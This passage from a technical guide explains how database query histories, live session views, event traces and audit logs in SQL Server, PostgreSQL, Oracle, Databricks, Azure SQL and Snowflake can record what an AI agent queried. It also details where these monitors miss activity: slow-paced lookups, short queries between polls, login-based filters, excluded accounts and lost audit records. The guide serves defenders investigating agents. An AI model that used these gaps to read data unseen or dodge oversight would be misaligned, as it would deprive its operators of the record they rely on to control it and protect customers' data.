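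The count may also include lookups from the company's customer service screen, which Query Store records in the same row if the screen sends the same statement with the same settings. An extra 50,000 lookups in an hour would stand out against the usual 3,000, but a slower agent's lookups might not. At one tool call every two seconds, roughly the pace measured in *DataWeave*, an agent would read 1,800 customers an hour and take nearly 28 hours to read them all. Query Store would spread these lookups over 28 or 29 hourly rows, none of them very unusual.

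If the program instead writes each id into the text of the SQL, SQL Server might still parameterise a statement this simple automatically and produce one row. Otherwise, Query Store would treat the lookups as 50,000 different queries that each ran once. In `ALL` mode, it would store every text and therefore every id, which reveals more than the parameterised version. In `AUTO` mode, none of the queries would come near 30 executions or the processor thresholds, so Query Store would keep no statistics for any of them. An agent could therefore read 50,000 people's contact details without appearing in this execution history, even if nobody had tried to hide anything.

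PostgreSQL would record either version of the program as a single entry for the agent's login, with 50,000 calls and 50,000 rows returned. The investigator can see which login read the rows, but needs earlier copies of the view to work out when.

### The same program in a per-statement history

In Databricks, the program would produce 50,000 rows. The first three might look like this, with most columns left out:

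| `start_time` | `executed_by` | `session_id` | `query_parameters` | `produced_rows` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05:00.02 | `assistant-svc` | `01f1-7c` | id: 20417 | 1 |
| 10:05:00.07 | `assistant-svc` | `01f1-7c` | id: 20418 | 1 |
| 10:05:00.12 | `assistant-svc` | `01f1-7c` | id: 20419 | 1 |

Here the investigator has the list of affected customers and can put the lookups in order, which may hint at their purpose. Ids that rise by one each time suggest that the agent was copying the table. If the ids jump around but all belong to customers with late orders, the agent was more likely working through a list for some task, though very inefficiently.

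Databricks' *Query history system table reference* describes several other columns that an aggregating store lacks. `executed_by` names the user who ran the statement, and `executed_as` names the user whose privileges it used, who may be different. The table counts rows read separately from rows returned. Each failed statement has its own row with an error message. Databricks gives the example of a user who lacks permission to read a table, a failure worth investigating when an agent causes it. A statement answered from cached results also gets a row, which includes the identifier of the statement that first produced the result.

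The user may still be a service account, as in the example, and in that case the history identifies only the account. The client supplies the name of the client application, and Databricks doesn't guarantee that the name will stay the same over time. Other columns can hold tags or identify a Databricks tool, such as its own data agent, as the source, but their contents depend on how the query was set up.

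Databricks replaces the query text with `<REDACTED>` for everyone except account administrators and members of a special group, because SQL often contains names and email addresses. A security analyst who isn't in the group can see that `assistant-svc` ran a `SELECT` that returned one row, but not which data the query selected. Databricks also compresses long statements and may cut them off at a character limit, so the end of a very long query written by an agent could be missing.

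Encryption can hide the text from administrators as well. If a company manages its own encryption keys, Databricks encrypts the statement text and error messages in this table until an administrator adds a key configuration. Nobody can decrypt earlier rows, so a company that waits until an incident to add the configuration can't read the queries that caused it.

The table only records queries from SQL warehouses (Databricks' dedicated query servers), serverless notebooks and jobs, and data pipelines. It doesn't record SQL that an agent runs from a notebook on an ordinary cluster. The table is also regional, so an investigator must check separately in each region where the company has workspaces.

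Rows typically become available within an hour, or later in a new workspace. The program in the example finishes in 40 minutes, so it could read all 50,000 records before its first query appeared in the history. The table is therefore useful for investigating the incident afterwards, but not for stopping it. Databricks' *System tables reference* gives a default retention period of 395 days, which an administrator can change to anything from 30 to 3,650 days.

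### Statements that nobody typed

A complete history includes queries that software sent on its own. In *Seeing unexpected system generated queries in the query history*, Khaitan (2025) explains why Databricks customers find unexpected `DESCRIBE TABLE EXTENDED` statements in their query history. Each starts with a comment that identifies it as coming from the SQL editor. The editor sends these statements to get the column names it needs for features such as autocomplete and error highlighting. The tool for browsing tables does the same. Khaitan says these queries are normal and safe, and users can reduce them by turning the features off.

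They make schema reading a less reliable sign of an agent, because a person can generate similar statements just by opening the editor. The comment makes them easy to filter out, but an agent or an intruder could copy it, so a filter should also check the client application and what the statement does. Query Store would not keep the comment, because it comes before the statement. SQL Server's `is_internal_query` column marks queries the engine generated itself, so it would not mark queries from an editor or an MCP server, which reach the engine like any other client's.

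The comparison below uses default settings, with `AUTO` as the capture mode for Query Store.

| | Query Store | `pg_stat_statements` | Databricks query history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | No login or session | Database user, no session | User, user whose privileges applied, session |
| Exact text | Yes, unless SQL Server replaced the literals; many rare, cheap queries missing | Placeholders instead of literals | Yes, for authorised readers, up to a character limit |
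| Parameter values | No column | No column | Yes, sometimes truncated |
| Rows | Average, minimum and maximum returned per interval | Running total | Read and returned, for each execution |
| Failed statements | Some, without the error message | No | Yes, with the error message |
| Delay | None after the statement finishes | None after the statement finishes | Typically up to an hour |
| Retention | 30 days, within 1,000 MB | Until a reset or removal for space | 395 days |

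## Live views and event traces: watching queries as they run

Query Store can count the 50,000 customer lookups in the earlier example, but it has no column for the login that sent them. Databricks records the login, but up to an hour late. A live view shows the login while the program is still running, but it keeps very little history, and a session's row disappears when the session closes.

### SQL Server's live views

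SQL Server's live views are called dynamic management views. The session view, `sys.dm_exec_sessions`, has a row for every open session, busy or idle. `sys.dm_exec_requests` lists only the requests that are executing at that moment, as Microsoft's *sys.dm_exec_requests (Transact-SQL)* explains. An administrator who wants to know what an agent is running now can join the two:

```sql
SELECT s.session_id, s.program_name, s.host_name, r.start_time, t.text
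FROM sys.dm_exec_requests AS r
JOIN sys.dm_exec_sessions AS s ON s.session_id = r.session_id
CROSS APPLY sys.dm_exec_sql_text(r.sql_handle) AS t
WHERE s.original_login_name = N'assistant-svc';
```

The filter uses `original_login_name`, the login that opened the session, because `login_name` can change. If a program uses `EXECUTE AS` to switch to another login's privileges partway through a session, `login_name` shows the new login.

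The program name is less reliable. Kelley (2018) uses this view to look for people who break company rules by connecting through Excel, but he treats a match as only a starting point because the application sets its own name. An MCP server could send its own name, the name of the library it uses to connect, or the name of another program.

An idle session's row still shows when the last request started and ended, running totals of reads, writes and rows returned, and the number of the last error, according to Microsoft. In SQL Server, error 207 means an invalid column name and error 229 means a denied permission. An investigator can therefore tell whether a failure by the agent was a wrong guess or an attempt to reach something forbidden, provided no later error has replaced it. The `status` column shows `dormant` if SQL Server has reset the session for a connection pool, in which case the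 next request may belong to a different task.

A third view, `sys.dm_exec_connections`, describes the network connection beneath each session. Microsoft's *sys.dm_exec_connections (Transact-SQL)* joins it to the session view to show the network protocol and authentication method. The view also has a reference to the last SQL the connection ran, so an administrator can often retrieve an idle session's last statement.

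### Query statistics in the plan cache

SQL Server keeps compiled plans in an area of memory called the plan cache so that it can reuse them. The view `sys.dm_exec_query_stats` has a row for each statement in a cached plan, with the number of executions, the time of the last one, and the total rows returned. The view resembles Query Store and also has no column for a login or session. Unlike in Query Store, a row lasts only as long as its plan stays in the cache, according to Microsoft's *sys.dm_exec_query_stats*.

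This cache can still hold queries that Query Store didn't record. Under the `AUTO` capture mode, Query Store ignores the agent's single lookup of a driver's phone number, but SQL Server may have cached the plan for it. An investigator who looks soon enough could find the statement's text and the time it ran. Packt's *Exploring the plan cache* notes that the view needs no configuration, but that SQL Server doesn't cache every query and can remove a cached plan at any time.

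How long a plan stays cached depends on memory and on what else the server is running. In a discussion under Brent Ozar's *#TSQL2sday*, Ozar explains that the count of plans from a previous day keeps changing because SQL Server removes older plans to make room for newer ones. According to an article on Simple Talk, the least interesting queries generally go first, so a lookup that ran once and used few resources is at risk of early removal, as it is in Query Store's cleanup. An agent that writes new SQL for every question also fills the cache faster, which shortens the history for everyone.

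People can also empty the cache by hand with `DBCC FREEPROCCACHE`, as SQLskills does at the start of a demonstration. Engineers sometimes run this command on production servers to get rid of a bad plan. Restarting SQL Server also empties the cache, so someone who restarts it to stop a runaway agent deletes these statistics. Terminating the agent's session deletes its row in the session view. If there is time, it is better to copy the views to a table before doing either.

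### PostgreSQL and Oracle

PostgreSQL puts most of this information in one view, `pg_stat_activity`. Each row includes the user, the application name, the client's IP address, the time the session began, and the text of a query. This is the query the session is currently running or, if the session is idle, the last one it ran, according to PostgreSQL's *The Cumulative Statistics System*. By default, PostgreSQL truncates the text at 1,024 bytes, which could cut off the end of an agent's long query, including the conditions that determine whose data it read.

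In this view, ordinary users see empty columns in the rows for other users' sessions, so a monitoring program needs membership of the role `pg_read_all_stats` or an equivalent privilege. Only a superuser, an account that bypasses permission checks, can turn off tracking of its own queries. An agent should not have such an account. If one does and turns tracking off, the session's state changes to `disabled`, which is a good reason for an alert.

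PostgreSQL collects the list of current queries when a transaction first reads it, then returns the same list until the transaction ends. A monitoring script that polls every ten seconds inside one long transaction would therefore miss any query that starts after the first poll. Using a new transaction for each poll or calling `pg_stat_clear_snapshot()` between polls prevents this.

PostgreSQL also keeps counters, such as the number of rows read from each table. These don't identify a user, but a sudden rise for `customers` may be the first sign that a program is copying the table. The counters survive an orderly shutdown but reset to zero after a crash or when a server is restored from a backup. So if an agent deletes a table and the company restores last night's backup, the restored database won't have the counters from before the incident.

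Oracle's equivalent is `V$SESSION`. It lists the database user and the client's operating system account, machine, process number and program, which can help separate two agents that share a login but run on different machines. An application can fill in other fields itself, including `MODULE` and `ACTION`, which some MCP servers use to label an agent's work. The view identifies the current and previous statements by a short code, and an investigator must look up their text in `V$SQL`, which is also in memory.

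| | SQL Server | PostgreSQL | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | `original_login_name`, `login_name` | `usename` | `USERNAME` |
| Client program | `program_name` | `application_name` | `PROGRAM` |
| Client machine | `host_name` | `client_addr`, `client_hostname` | `MACHINE`, `TERMINAL` |
| Operating system account | `nt_user_name`, for Windows logins | No column | `OSUSER` |
| Session start | `login_time` | `backend_start` | `LOGON_TIME` |
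| Current statement | Through `sys.dm_exec_requests` | `query` | `SQL_ID` |
| Last statement, if idle | Through `sys.dm_exec_connections` | `query` | `PREV_SQL_ID` |

### How likely a poll is to catch a statement

Live views show only current activity, so monitoring programs poll them, reading them at regular intervals and storing the results. The longer a statement runs, the more likely a poll is to catch it.

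Suppose a program polls every *T* seconds and a statement runs for *d* seconds, starting at a random moment. If *d* is at least *T*, at least one poll must fall while the statement is running. If *d* is shorter, a poll catches the statement only if it starts within the *d* seconds before that poll. Those moments make up *d*/*T* of the possible starting times, so the probability of catching the statement is min(1, *d*/*T*).

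If a monitor polls the live view every 10 seconds, the probability of catching a lookup that runs for 0.04 seconds is 0.04/10, or 0.4%. Liu and colleagues counted about 13 queries for each task their agent attempted. If all 13 were this short and ran at independent times, the probability of catching at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.004)^13, or about 5%. An agent's queries come in bursts, so their times aren't independent, but this hardly changes the answer. If all 13 ran one after another within 10 seconds, the probability would be 13 × 0.4%, or 5.2%.

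Polling more often helps, at a price:

| Time between polls | Chance of catching one 0.04-second statement | Chance of catching at least one of 13 | Polls per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.4% | 5% | 8,640 |
| 1 second | 4% | 41% | 86,400 |
| 0.1 seconds | 40% | 99.9% | 864,000 |

Even in the last row, the query that matters has a 60% chance of going unseen, although catching any one of the 13 would show that the agent was active.

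Polling catches long queries much more reliably than short ones. The harmless ten-year comparison for the finance director might run for 25 seconds, so a 10-second poll would catch it two or three times. The unneeded lookup of a driver's phone number would be caught only about once in every 250 times it ran. This bias suits a performance engineer, who is looking for heavy queries, but here polling would usually miss the suspicious query because it is light. MotherDuck's median agent query scanned far fewer rows than the median human one, so polling probably misses a larger share of agents' queries than of people's.

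When a program runs many short statements, the expected number that polling catches is their total running time divided by the polling interval. If each of the 50,000 customer lookups took 2 milliseconds, they would run for 100 seconds in total, and polling every 10 seconds would catch about ten of them. Those ten would be enough to notice the program and the login it uses, but far too few to work out which customers it read.

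### Evidence that outlasts the statement

The formula applies to running statements, but some columns still show a statement after it finishes. In PostgreSQL, a finished query stays visible until the session runs another or closes. MotherDuck measured a median gap of 4 seconds between agent queries. If each gap is that long, a 0.04-second query remains visible for just over 4 seconds, and polling every 10 seconds has a 40% chance of catching it. This estimate holds only if the agent has the session to itself. In a busy connection pool, another task's query may replace the agent's within milliseconds.

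SQL Server's running totals can reveal activity between polls. If a session had returned 1,200 rows at one poll and 51,200 at the next, it returned 50,000 rows in between, even if neither poll caught a statement running. Oracle's `FIXED_TABLE_SEQUENCE` column is designed for this purpose. Its value rises when a session has completed a call since the last poll, so a monitor can skip sessions whose value hasn't changed. None of these columns helps if the agent connects, runs its statements and disconnects between polls, as the agent in Oracle's SQLcl walkthrough might.

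Oracle also has a built-in poller that samples active sessions every second and stores the statement's identifier with each session, according to Oracle's *Overview of Active Session History*. Oracle's *V$ACTIVE_SESSION_HISTORY* defines a session as active if it is using the processor or waiting for something other than its client. The sampler therefore skips the session while the model composes its next query. The chances of catching a query are those in the one-second row of the table.

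The chance of finding a short statement in Oracle's samples falls with time. According to the reference site Morgan's Library, Oracle holds the samples in memory for about half an hour, then writes only one in ten to disk. An investigator who arrives the next day has the equivalent of a poll every 10 seconds, which gives a 0.4% chance of finding any particular short statement.

### Event traces: recording each statement as it finishes

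An event trace avoids the sampling problem because it doesn't depend on polling at the right moment. In SQL Server's Extended Events, an administrator sets up a trace by creating an event session. An event session is a stored definition of which events to record and where to put them, not a connection to the database as the name might suggest.

The definition below records completed requests from one agent's login. It broadly follows a template in *Configuring Query Completion and Query Error Capture on SQL Server*, a guide for customers of the monitoring company Datadog, but it filters by login instead of duration and writes to a file instead of memory.

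```sql
CREATE EVENT SESSION agent_statements ON SERVER
ADD EVENT sqlserver.sql_batch_completed (
    ACTION (sqlserver.server_principal_name, sqlserver.client_app_name,
            sqlserver.session_id, sqlserver.sql_text)
    WHERE (sqlserver.server_principal_name = N'assistant-svc')
),
ADD EVENT sqlserver.rpc_completed (
    ACTION (sqlserver.server_principal_name, sqlserver.client_app_name,
            sqlserver.session_id, sqlserver.sql_text)
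    WHERE (sqlserver.server_principal_name = N'assistant-svc')
)
ADD TARGET package0.event_file (
    SET filename = N'agent_statements.xel',
        max_file_size = (100), max_rollover_files = (10)
)
WITH (
    EVENT_RETENTION_MODE = ALLOW_SINGLE_EVENT_LOSS,
    MAX_DISPATCH_LATENCY = 30 SECONDS,
    STARTUP_STATE = ON
);
ALTER EVENT SESSION agent_statements ON SERVER STATE = START;
```

An event is a point in the engine's work where it can produce a record. `sql_batch_completed` happens when SQL Server finishes a batch of SQL text, and `rpc_completed` happens when it finishes a remote procedure call, which is how many client libraries send statements with parameters. The definition needs both because an agent's tools may use either. A batch can contain several statements, and this trace would record the whole batch as one event with its full text.

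The condition after `WHERE` is the predicate. SQL Server checks it each time one of the events happens and goes no further if the login doesn't match. If the login matches, SQL Server runs the actions, which add information the event doesn't contain, in this case the login, client application, session ID and SQL text. The event itself supplies measurements such as duration and row count.

SQL Server then places the record in a fixed-size memory buffer and later moves it to the target, here a set of files. Records wait in the buffer for up to 30 seconds by default, according to Microsoft's *ALTER EVENT SESSION (Transact-SQL)*, so a crash can destroy the last half minute of evidence. `STARTUP_STATE = ON` makes the trace start again after the server restarts. An example in SQLskills' *Extended Events Series (3 of 31)* that writes out every option sets this one to `OFF`, which would leave a trace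 stopped after a restart until somebody noticed.

With this trace running, the lookup of the driver's phone number produces one record, with the driver's id, the login and the time to a fraction of a second. The program that reads 50,000 customers produces 50,000 records. If the program sends each id as a parameter, the `rpc_completed` event includes it, so the company would have the list of affected customers that Query Store couldn't supply.

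Capturing failed statements requires another event. Datadog's template has a second event session that records `error_reported`, for errors of severity 11 and above, and `attention`, which occurs when a client cancels a query or times out. The errors recorded include wrong column names and denied permissions. Query Store probably never captures these wrong guesses by the agent.

### Where a trace loses or omits statements

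SQL Server can produce events faster than it writes them to the target. By default (`ALLOW_SINGLE_EVENT_LOSS`), it drops single events when all the buffers are full. Under `ALLOW_MULTIPLE_EVENT_LOSS`, it can drop a whole buffer at once. `NO_EVENT_LOSS` keeps every event by making the tasks that produce them wait for buffer space. Microsoft's *sys.server_event_sessions (Transact-SQL)* warns that this may slow the server noticeably, which is hard to justify on a database that takes customers' orders.

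Kehayias's *Understanding Event Loss with Extended Events* (2019) describes a trace that records every lock SQL Server acquires or releases, with 4 MB of buffer memory. Under a test workload, the trace quickly began dropping events. A trace of one agent's completed requests produces far fewer records, so loss should be rare, but it is most likely during a burst of activity, which may be what the investigator wants to see. The view `sys.dm_xe_sessions` counts dropped events while the trace is running, and an investigator should check it before concluding that a statement never ran.

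Files also have a size limit. Kehayias's example keeps up to four files of 5 MB each, and SQL Server deletes the oldest when it needs a new one. If each record took about 1 KB, those 20 MB would hold about 20,000 records. The program that reads 21 customers a second would fill that space in 16 minutes. SQL Server would then start deleting the oldest records, leaving only about the last 20,000 ids. The definition above allows 1,000 MB, enough for about a million records. To keep more than that, somebody has to copy the files elsewhere.

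A trace that keeps its records in memory has less room. Datadog's template uses a ring buffer, which discards the oldest events as new ones arrive. The template limits the buffer to 1 MB because larger buffers may lose data, and Datadog collects only the latest 1,000 events at each interval. At 21 lookups a second, 1,000 events cover about 48 seconds.

Filters cause a loss that is harder to notice, because nothing counts the events they exclude. Datadog's template captures only queries that run for more than one second. That is reasonable for finding slow queries, but it would exclude every 0.04-second lookup in this section, whether there were 13 or 50,000. An organisation may therefore believe it is tracing all its agents' queries when it is tracing only the slow ones. Lowering the threshold captures more, but Datadog warns that setting it too low can slow the server and overflow the buffer.

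A filter on the agent's login fails when the agent connects with a different login. A developer might give the agent a saved connection with an administrator's password, or the company might switch to on-behalf-of access, where the agent's queries arrive under the names of the people it serves. In either case, the trace above would record nothing and give no warning. Filtering by client application instead would depend on a name that the client chooses. Datadog also shows how to exclude its own login from the trace to save space, but anyone who obtained that login's password could then send queries that the trace does not record.

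A trace of completed requests also records long ones late. If an agent starts a two-hour scan of the customer table, `sys.dm_exec_requests` shows it immediately, but the trace records nothing until the scan finishes. Polling is good at catching long statements, so it complements tracing, which is good at recording short ones.

### What tracing costs

The documentation has little information on how much overhead a trace adds. Datadog describes Extended Events as lightweight but able to add some load, and gives no figure. SQLskills' *An XEvent a Day (26 of 31)* describes a trade-off between limiting the effect on performance and guaranteeing that every event is captured. The overhead depends mainly on how many events match and how much data the actions collect, so tracing one agent's login should add much less load than tracing all users. An administrator who needs a figure would have to run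 the usual workload on a test server with and without the trace.

If a trace slows the server, Datadog suggests raising the threshold, adding filters or turning the trace off during peak load. Turning it off would create a gap at the same times every day, when an unusual query is also hardest to pick out by other means.

The records also pose a privacy risk because they contain complete SQL, which may include customers' names or even passwords. Datadog therefore doesn't collect raw statements unless a customer turns on that option. If a company leaves it off, its monitoring tool will have the performance figures but not the values an investigator would want.

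### PostgreSQL's statement log

PostgreSQL's counterpart to this kind of trace is its server log, a text file where it can record each statement. Two settings control most of what is logged. `log_statement` selects statements by type. Its `ddl` value covers changes to the structure of the database, `mod` adds changes to data, and `all` includes reads. The default is `none`. `log_min_duration_statement` selects statements by running time. A value of 0 logs every completed statement with its duration, and a value of 1,000 logs only those that took at least 1,000 milliseconds, which would omit an agent's short lookups, as Datadog's threshold does.

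An administrator can apply either setting to a single login, much like the predicate in the SQL Server example:

```sql
ALTER ROLE "assistant-svc" SET log_min_duration_statement = 0;
```

The new setting applies only to sessions that begin after the change. If the agent uses a connection pool, sessions that are already open keep the old setting until the pool replaces them, so an administrator who changes the setting during an incident should also restart the pool.

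By default, the prefix on each log line contains only the time and process ID. Unless an administrator adds the user, application name and client address to the `log_line_prefix` setting, an investigator won't know who sent each statement. When a program sends parameters separately from the statement, PostgreSQL normally logs their values on a following line, so the log would contain all 50,000 customer ids. The log doesn't contain the number of rows each statement returned.

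By default, PostgreSQL logs each error with the statement that caused it, whereas `pg_stat_statements` omits failed statements. The log would show both an agent's wrong guess at the column name `promised_date` and its attempt to read a forbidden table, with different error messages, even if nobody had set up monitoring for agents.

PostgreSQL also handles overload differently from Extended Events. Its logging collector, the process that writes the log files, doesn't drop messages. If it falls behind, other database processes wait, so heavy logging can slow down everyone's queries. If the administrator sends the log to the operating system's syslog service instead, that service may drop messages under load. PostgreSQL starts new log files at intervals but doesn't generally delete old ones, so an agent that generates many log entries is more likely to fill the disk than to cause its earlier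 entries to be lost.

The optional module `auto_explain` adds the execution plan to the log for statements that run longer than a chosen time. As in SQL Server, the plan names the tables beneath a view, so it can show that a query on a view named `weekly_summary` read `customers`. With the `log_analyze` setting, the plan also includes the actual number of rows at each step, which the ordinary log lacks. This setting can slow queries, because PostgreSQL must take measurements for every statement, including those that finish too quickly to be logged. Turning off the timing of individual steps reduces the slowdown and keeps the row counts.

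## Security audit logs: who touched which data

PostgreSQL's `auto_explain` shows the tables beneath a view only for queries that run longer than a set time. An audit log can select queries by the data they read instead, so a company that must account for every read of its payroll table can record them all, no matter who runs the query or how long it takes.

Administrators declare in advance what the database must audit, and auditors can ask to see that policy. STIG Viewer (2025), a site that publishes the US Defense Department's security checklists, has a check for SQL Server 2022 that a server fails if nobody has documented what it must audit. An audit record names the account and usually the object it touched. According to SQL Server's documentation, the database carries on if it can't record performance data, but a company may prefer the query to fail if the database can't write an audit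 record.

### SQL Server Audit, step by step

SQL Server Audit uses Extended Events to collect its records, but administrators configure it through separate objects. An audit sets where the records go and what SQL Server does if it can't write them. A specification lists which actions to record. Each audit can have one specification for the whole server and one for each database, according to Microsoft. The definition below, adapted from an example by Microsoft, records every read of a table of employees:

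```sql
USE master;
GO
CREATE SERVER AUDIT payroll_reads
TO FILE (FILEPATH = 'E:\Audit\', MAXSIZE = 500 MB, MAX_ROLLOVER_FILES = 50)
WITH (QUEUE_DELAY = 1000, ON_FAILURE = CONTINUE);
GO
ALTER SERVER AUDIT payroll_reads WITH (STATE = ON);
GO
USE hr;
GO
CREATE DATABASE AUDIT SPECIFICATION payroll_reads_spec
FOR SERVER AUDIT payroll_reads
ADD (SELECT ON OBJECT::dbo.employees BY [public])
WITH (STATE = ON);
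```

The `ADD` line contains the policy. Every database user belongs to the role `public`, so the policy still applies if the agent connects as an unexpected user. The event trace described earlier filtered on the agent's login and would have missed those queries. Administrators appear in each database as the user `dbo`, so Microsoft advises auditing `dbo` to cover them.

A specification can also contain action groups, which are predefined sets of related actions. Microsoft's *SQL Server Audit Action Groups and Actions* describes how an audit can combine groups with individual actions, such as `SELECT` on one table. Where a site must audit reads, the Defense Department check tests for `SCHEMA_OBJECT_ACCESS_GROUP`. This group covers access to tables and views across the whole server, so it produces a much larger log.

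A new SQL Server audit records nothing until someone turns it on. Auditing can also stop when someone moves a database to another server by attaching its files. The audit specification moves with the database, but the audit it belongs to stays on the old server, so auditing stops until an administrator reconnects the specification to an audit. An investigator who finds an empty log should first check `sys.dm_server_audit_status`, which shows whether each audit is running.

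Once the audit is running, a query on `employees` raises an event, and SQL Server puts a record in a queue. By default, the record can wait up to a second before SQL Server processes it, compared with 30 seconds in an ordinary event trace. SQL Server then writes it to the target, which is a file or one of two Windows event logs.

The record includes the time, session, login, database, object and SQL text, and recent versions add the client's address and application name. Like the session view, it has both the current login and the one that opened the session. According to Microsoft, the `succeeded` column shows only whether the permission check passed, except for login events. If an agent has permission to read a table but its query fails with a division by zero, the column still contains 1.

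Each SQL Server audit record holds up to 4,000 characters of SQL. SQL Server splits a longer statement across several records with rising sequence numbers, according to Microsoft's *SQL Server Audit Records*. Counting records can therefore overstate how many queries an agent ran, particularly if it writes long ones.

### When the database cannot write a record

If the disk with the audit files fills up, the `ON_FAILURE` setting determines how SQL Server responds. With `CONTINUE`, the default, queries run as usual but SQL Server doesn't keep their audit records, which Microsoft warns can allow unaudited activity. With `FAIL_OPERATION`, any action that would produce an audit record fails, while other work continues. In the example above, nobody could read `employees`, but the warehouse could still ship orders. `SHUTDOWN` stops the whole server.

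`FAIL_OPERATION` seems best for a narrow policy on sensitive data, because an audit failure affects only the audited tables. If the policy covered every statement, `FAIL_OPERATION` would stop nearly all work, much like `SHUTDOWN`. Both strict settings are also riskier with an agent, since a program that loops through 50,000 records can fill the space for audit files much faster than a clerk could.

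The file limits involve a similar choice. `MAX_ROLLOVER_FILES`, as in the example, makes SQL Server delete the oldest file when it needs a new one. `MAX_FILES` keeps every file but makes audited actions fail once the limit is reached. A company that must keep every record without stopping work has to copy the files elsewhere before either limit is reached.

### Azure SQL auditing

Azure SQL Database uses the same record format, but its default policy is broader. When an administrator enables auditing for a server, the default action groups cover every completed SQL batch and every successful or failed login (Agarwal, 2026, *Understanding action_id discrepancies in Azure SQL Database Audit Logs*). The audit log therefore records the agent's single lookup of a driver's phone number, which Query Store would not capture under `AUTO`.

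Agarwal describes a customer whose two servers recorded changes to database objects differently. One gave them the action codes `AL`, `CR` and `DR`, for alter, create and drop. The other used the default policy, which gave them all the code `BCM`, for a completed batch. The difference disrupted the customer's compliance software, and a detector that looked for `DR` to find dropped tables would have found none on the second server.

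Agarwal solved the problem by giving both servers the same list of action groups. The command in the post names only groups for changes to objects, users and roles, and afterwards the server recorded object changes under their own codes "instead of BCM". The new list therefore appears to replace the defaults. If so, the server would no longer record an agent's `SELECT` statements, and an administrator who copies the command would need to add the batch group to record them.

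Azure's records also have some fields that SQL Server's lack. These hold the number of rows returned, sensitivity labels if the company has classified its columns, and the application in on-behalf-of access (`obo_middle_tier_app_id`). Error numbers can appear in a general field named `additional_information`, and *Azure Sentinel SQL Solution Query Deep-Dive* (McElroy and Karpovsky, 2021) extracts them from it. The error numbers remove some of the ambiguity of `succeeded`.

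The service prioritizes the database's availability and performance over a complete log. Microsoft warns that during very high activity or network load, the service may let transactions proceed without recording every event. It also cuts off statements after 4,000 characters, so the record of a long query might lack the `WHERE` clause that determined whose data the agent read. The log also omits failed logins through Microsoft Entra ID, the company's identity service, because Entra rejects them before they reach the database. An investigator has to look for those in Entra's own log.

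Auditing covers read-only replicas automatically, whereas Query Store may omit them. Since a redesign in July 2025, server-level auditing has put records from all databases and replicas in a single folder named `master`. Scripts written before then may still check the old folder for each database and find no new records.

### pgAudit's two modes

PostgreSQL users can get similar records from pgAudit, an open-source extension that writes to PostgreSQL's ordinary server log. According to pgAudit's *Open Source PostgreSQL Audit Logging*, PostgreSQL's `log_statement` setting records what the user requested, while pgAudit records what the database did to satisfy the request. In the document's example, a block of code joins the strings `import` and `ant_table` and creates a table with the resulting name. Searching the `log_statement` output for `important_table` finds nothing, but pgAudit also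 logs the inner command, with the table's full name. Agents that can run code may well build SQL this way, simply because it is convenient.

Session mode records classes of statement, such as `READ`, `WRITE` or `DDL`. An administrator can turn it on for one login, as Google Cloud's *Configure logging behavior* shows, which suits an agent with its own account:

```sql
ALTER ROLE "assistant-svc" SET pgaudit.log = 'read, write';
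```

By default, pgAudit's session mode writes a single entry for a read and leaves the object name empty. With `pgaudit.log_relation` on, it writes an entry for each table or view in the statement, so an investigator can search by name without parsing SQL.

Object mode starts from the data. The administrator creates a role that nobody logs in with and grants it permissions on whatever the company wants to watch. pgAudit then records any statement that uses one of those permissions, whoever sends it. The permission can be for a single column:

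```sql
ALTER DATABASE hr SET pgaudit.role = 'auditor';
GRANT SELECT (salary) ON employees TO auditor;
```

After this, `SELECT salary FROM employees` leaves an audit entry, but `SELECT name FROM employees` doesn't. `SELECT *` should also leave one, because it includes the salary column without naming it. Object mode doesn't cover `TRUNCATE`, which empties a table, and it doesn't log access to a new table until somebody grants the role permission on it. So if an agent copies `employees` into a new table, later reads of the copy would go unrecorded.

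pgAudit can't offer SQL Server's choice of failing a query when logging fails. pgAudit's *Caveats* describes its logging as best-effort. PostgreSQL doesn't save each entry to disk at the same moment as the transaction, so a crash or a full disk can leave a committed change with no audit entry. The reverse can happen as well, since pgAudit writes an entry when a statement executes and keeps it if the database later rolls the change back.

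### Oracle unified auditing

Oracle's unified auditing also uses named policies, which an administrator creates and then turns on:

```sql
CREATE AUDIT POLICY employee_reads ACTIONS SELECT ON hr.employees;
AUDIT POLICY employee_reads;
```

The second command applies the policy to everyone, and adding `BY` would limit it to chosen users. Oracle collects the records in one view, `UNIFIED_AUDIT_TRAIL`, with columns for the database user, client program, object, SQL text and parameter values. It has separate roles for managing audit policies and reading the records, so a security analyst can search the log without being able to turn auditing off.

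### A harmless-looking view

Suppose that the HR database contains this view, which somebody made for a planning report:

```sql
CREATE VIEW office_headcount AS
SELECT office, COUNT(*) AS people, AVG(salary) AS cost_index
FROM employees
WHERE status = 'active'
GROUP BY office;
```

A manager asks the assistant how many people work in York, and the agent runs:

```sql
SELECT * FROM office_headcount WHERE office = 'York';
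```

The York office has one employee, so the result is a count of 1 and that person's exact salary, labeled `cost_index`. The manager asked only for a headcount, and the agent may not know what the column means.

Later, the company wants to know who has read salary data. If it has only a statement log, it will probably search for "salary" or "employees" and miss the agent's query, which contains neither word. Somebody could first list every view that uses the column and then search for those names. But views can depend on other views, and their definitions change. If a developer has since removed `cost_index`, anyone checking the current definition could wrongly conclude that the query was harmless.

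The cloud data warehouse Snowflake avoids this problem with a view named `ACCESS_HISTORY`, which records the objects and columns each query used. Snowflake's *Access History* explains how it divides them. The `direct_objects_accessed` column contains what the query named, and `base_objects_accessed` contains the tables the data came from, including columns used only to filter rows. For the York query, the two kinds of log would differ as follows:

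| | Statement log | `ACCESS_HISTORY` |
|---|---|---|
| Account | `ASSISTANT_SVC` | `ASSISTANT_SVC` |
| SQL text | Complete | None, but the query ID leads to it in `QUERY_HISTORY` |
| Object the query named | Only within the text | `OFFICE_HEADCOUNT`, with `OFFICE`, `PEOPLE` and `COST_INDEX` |
| Table behind it | Not recorded | `EMPLOYEES`, with `OFFICE`, `SALARY` and `STATUS` |
| Search for "salary" | No match | Match |

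An investigator can then find everyone who has read the table in the past 30 days, directly or through any view:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT user_name
FROM snowflake.account_usage.access_history,
     LATERAL FLATTEN(base_objects_accessed) f
WHERE f.value:"objectName"::string = 'HR.PUBLIC.EMPLOYEES'
  AND query_start_time >= DATEADD('day', -30, CURRENT_TIMESTAMP());
```

The `policies_referenced` column records any masking policy Snowflake applied. Such a policy hides or alters a column's values for some users, so the investigator would check whether it concealed the salary before concluding that the agent saw it. Since August 2026, an `agents_info` column has also identified agents that read data on a user's behalf.

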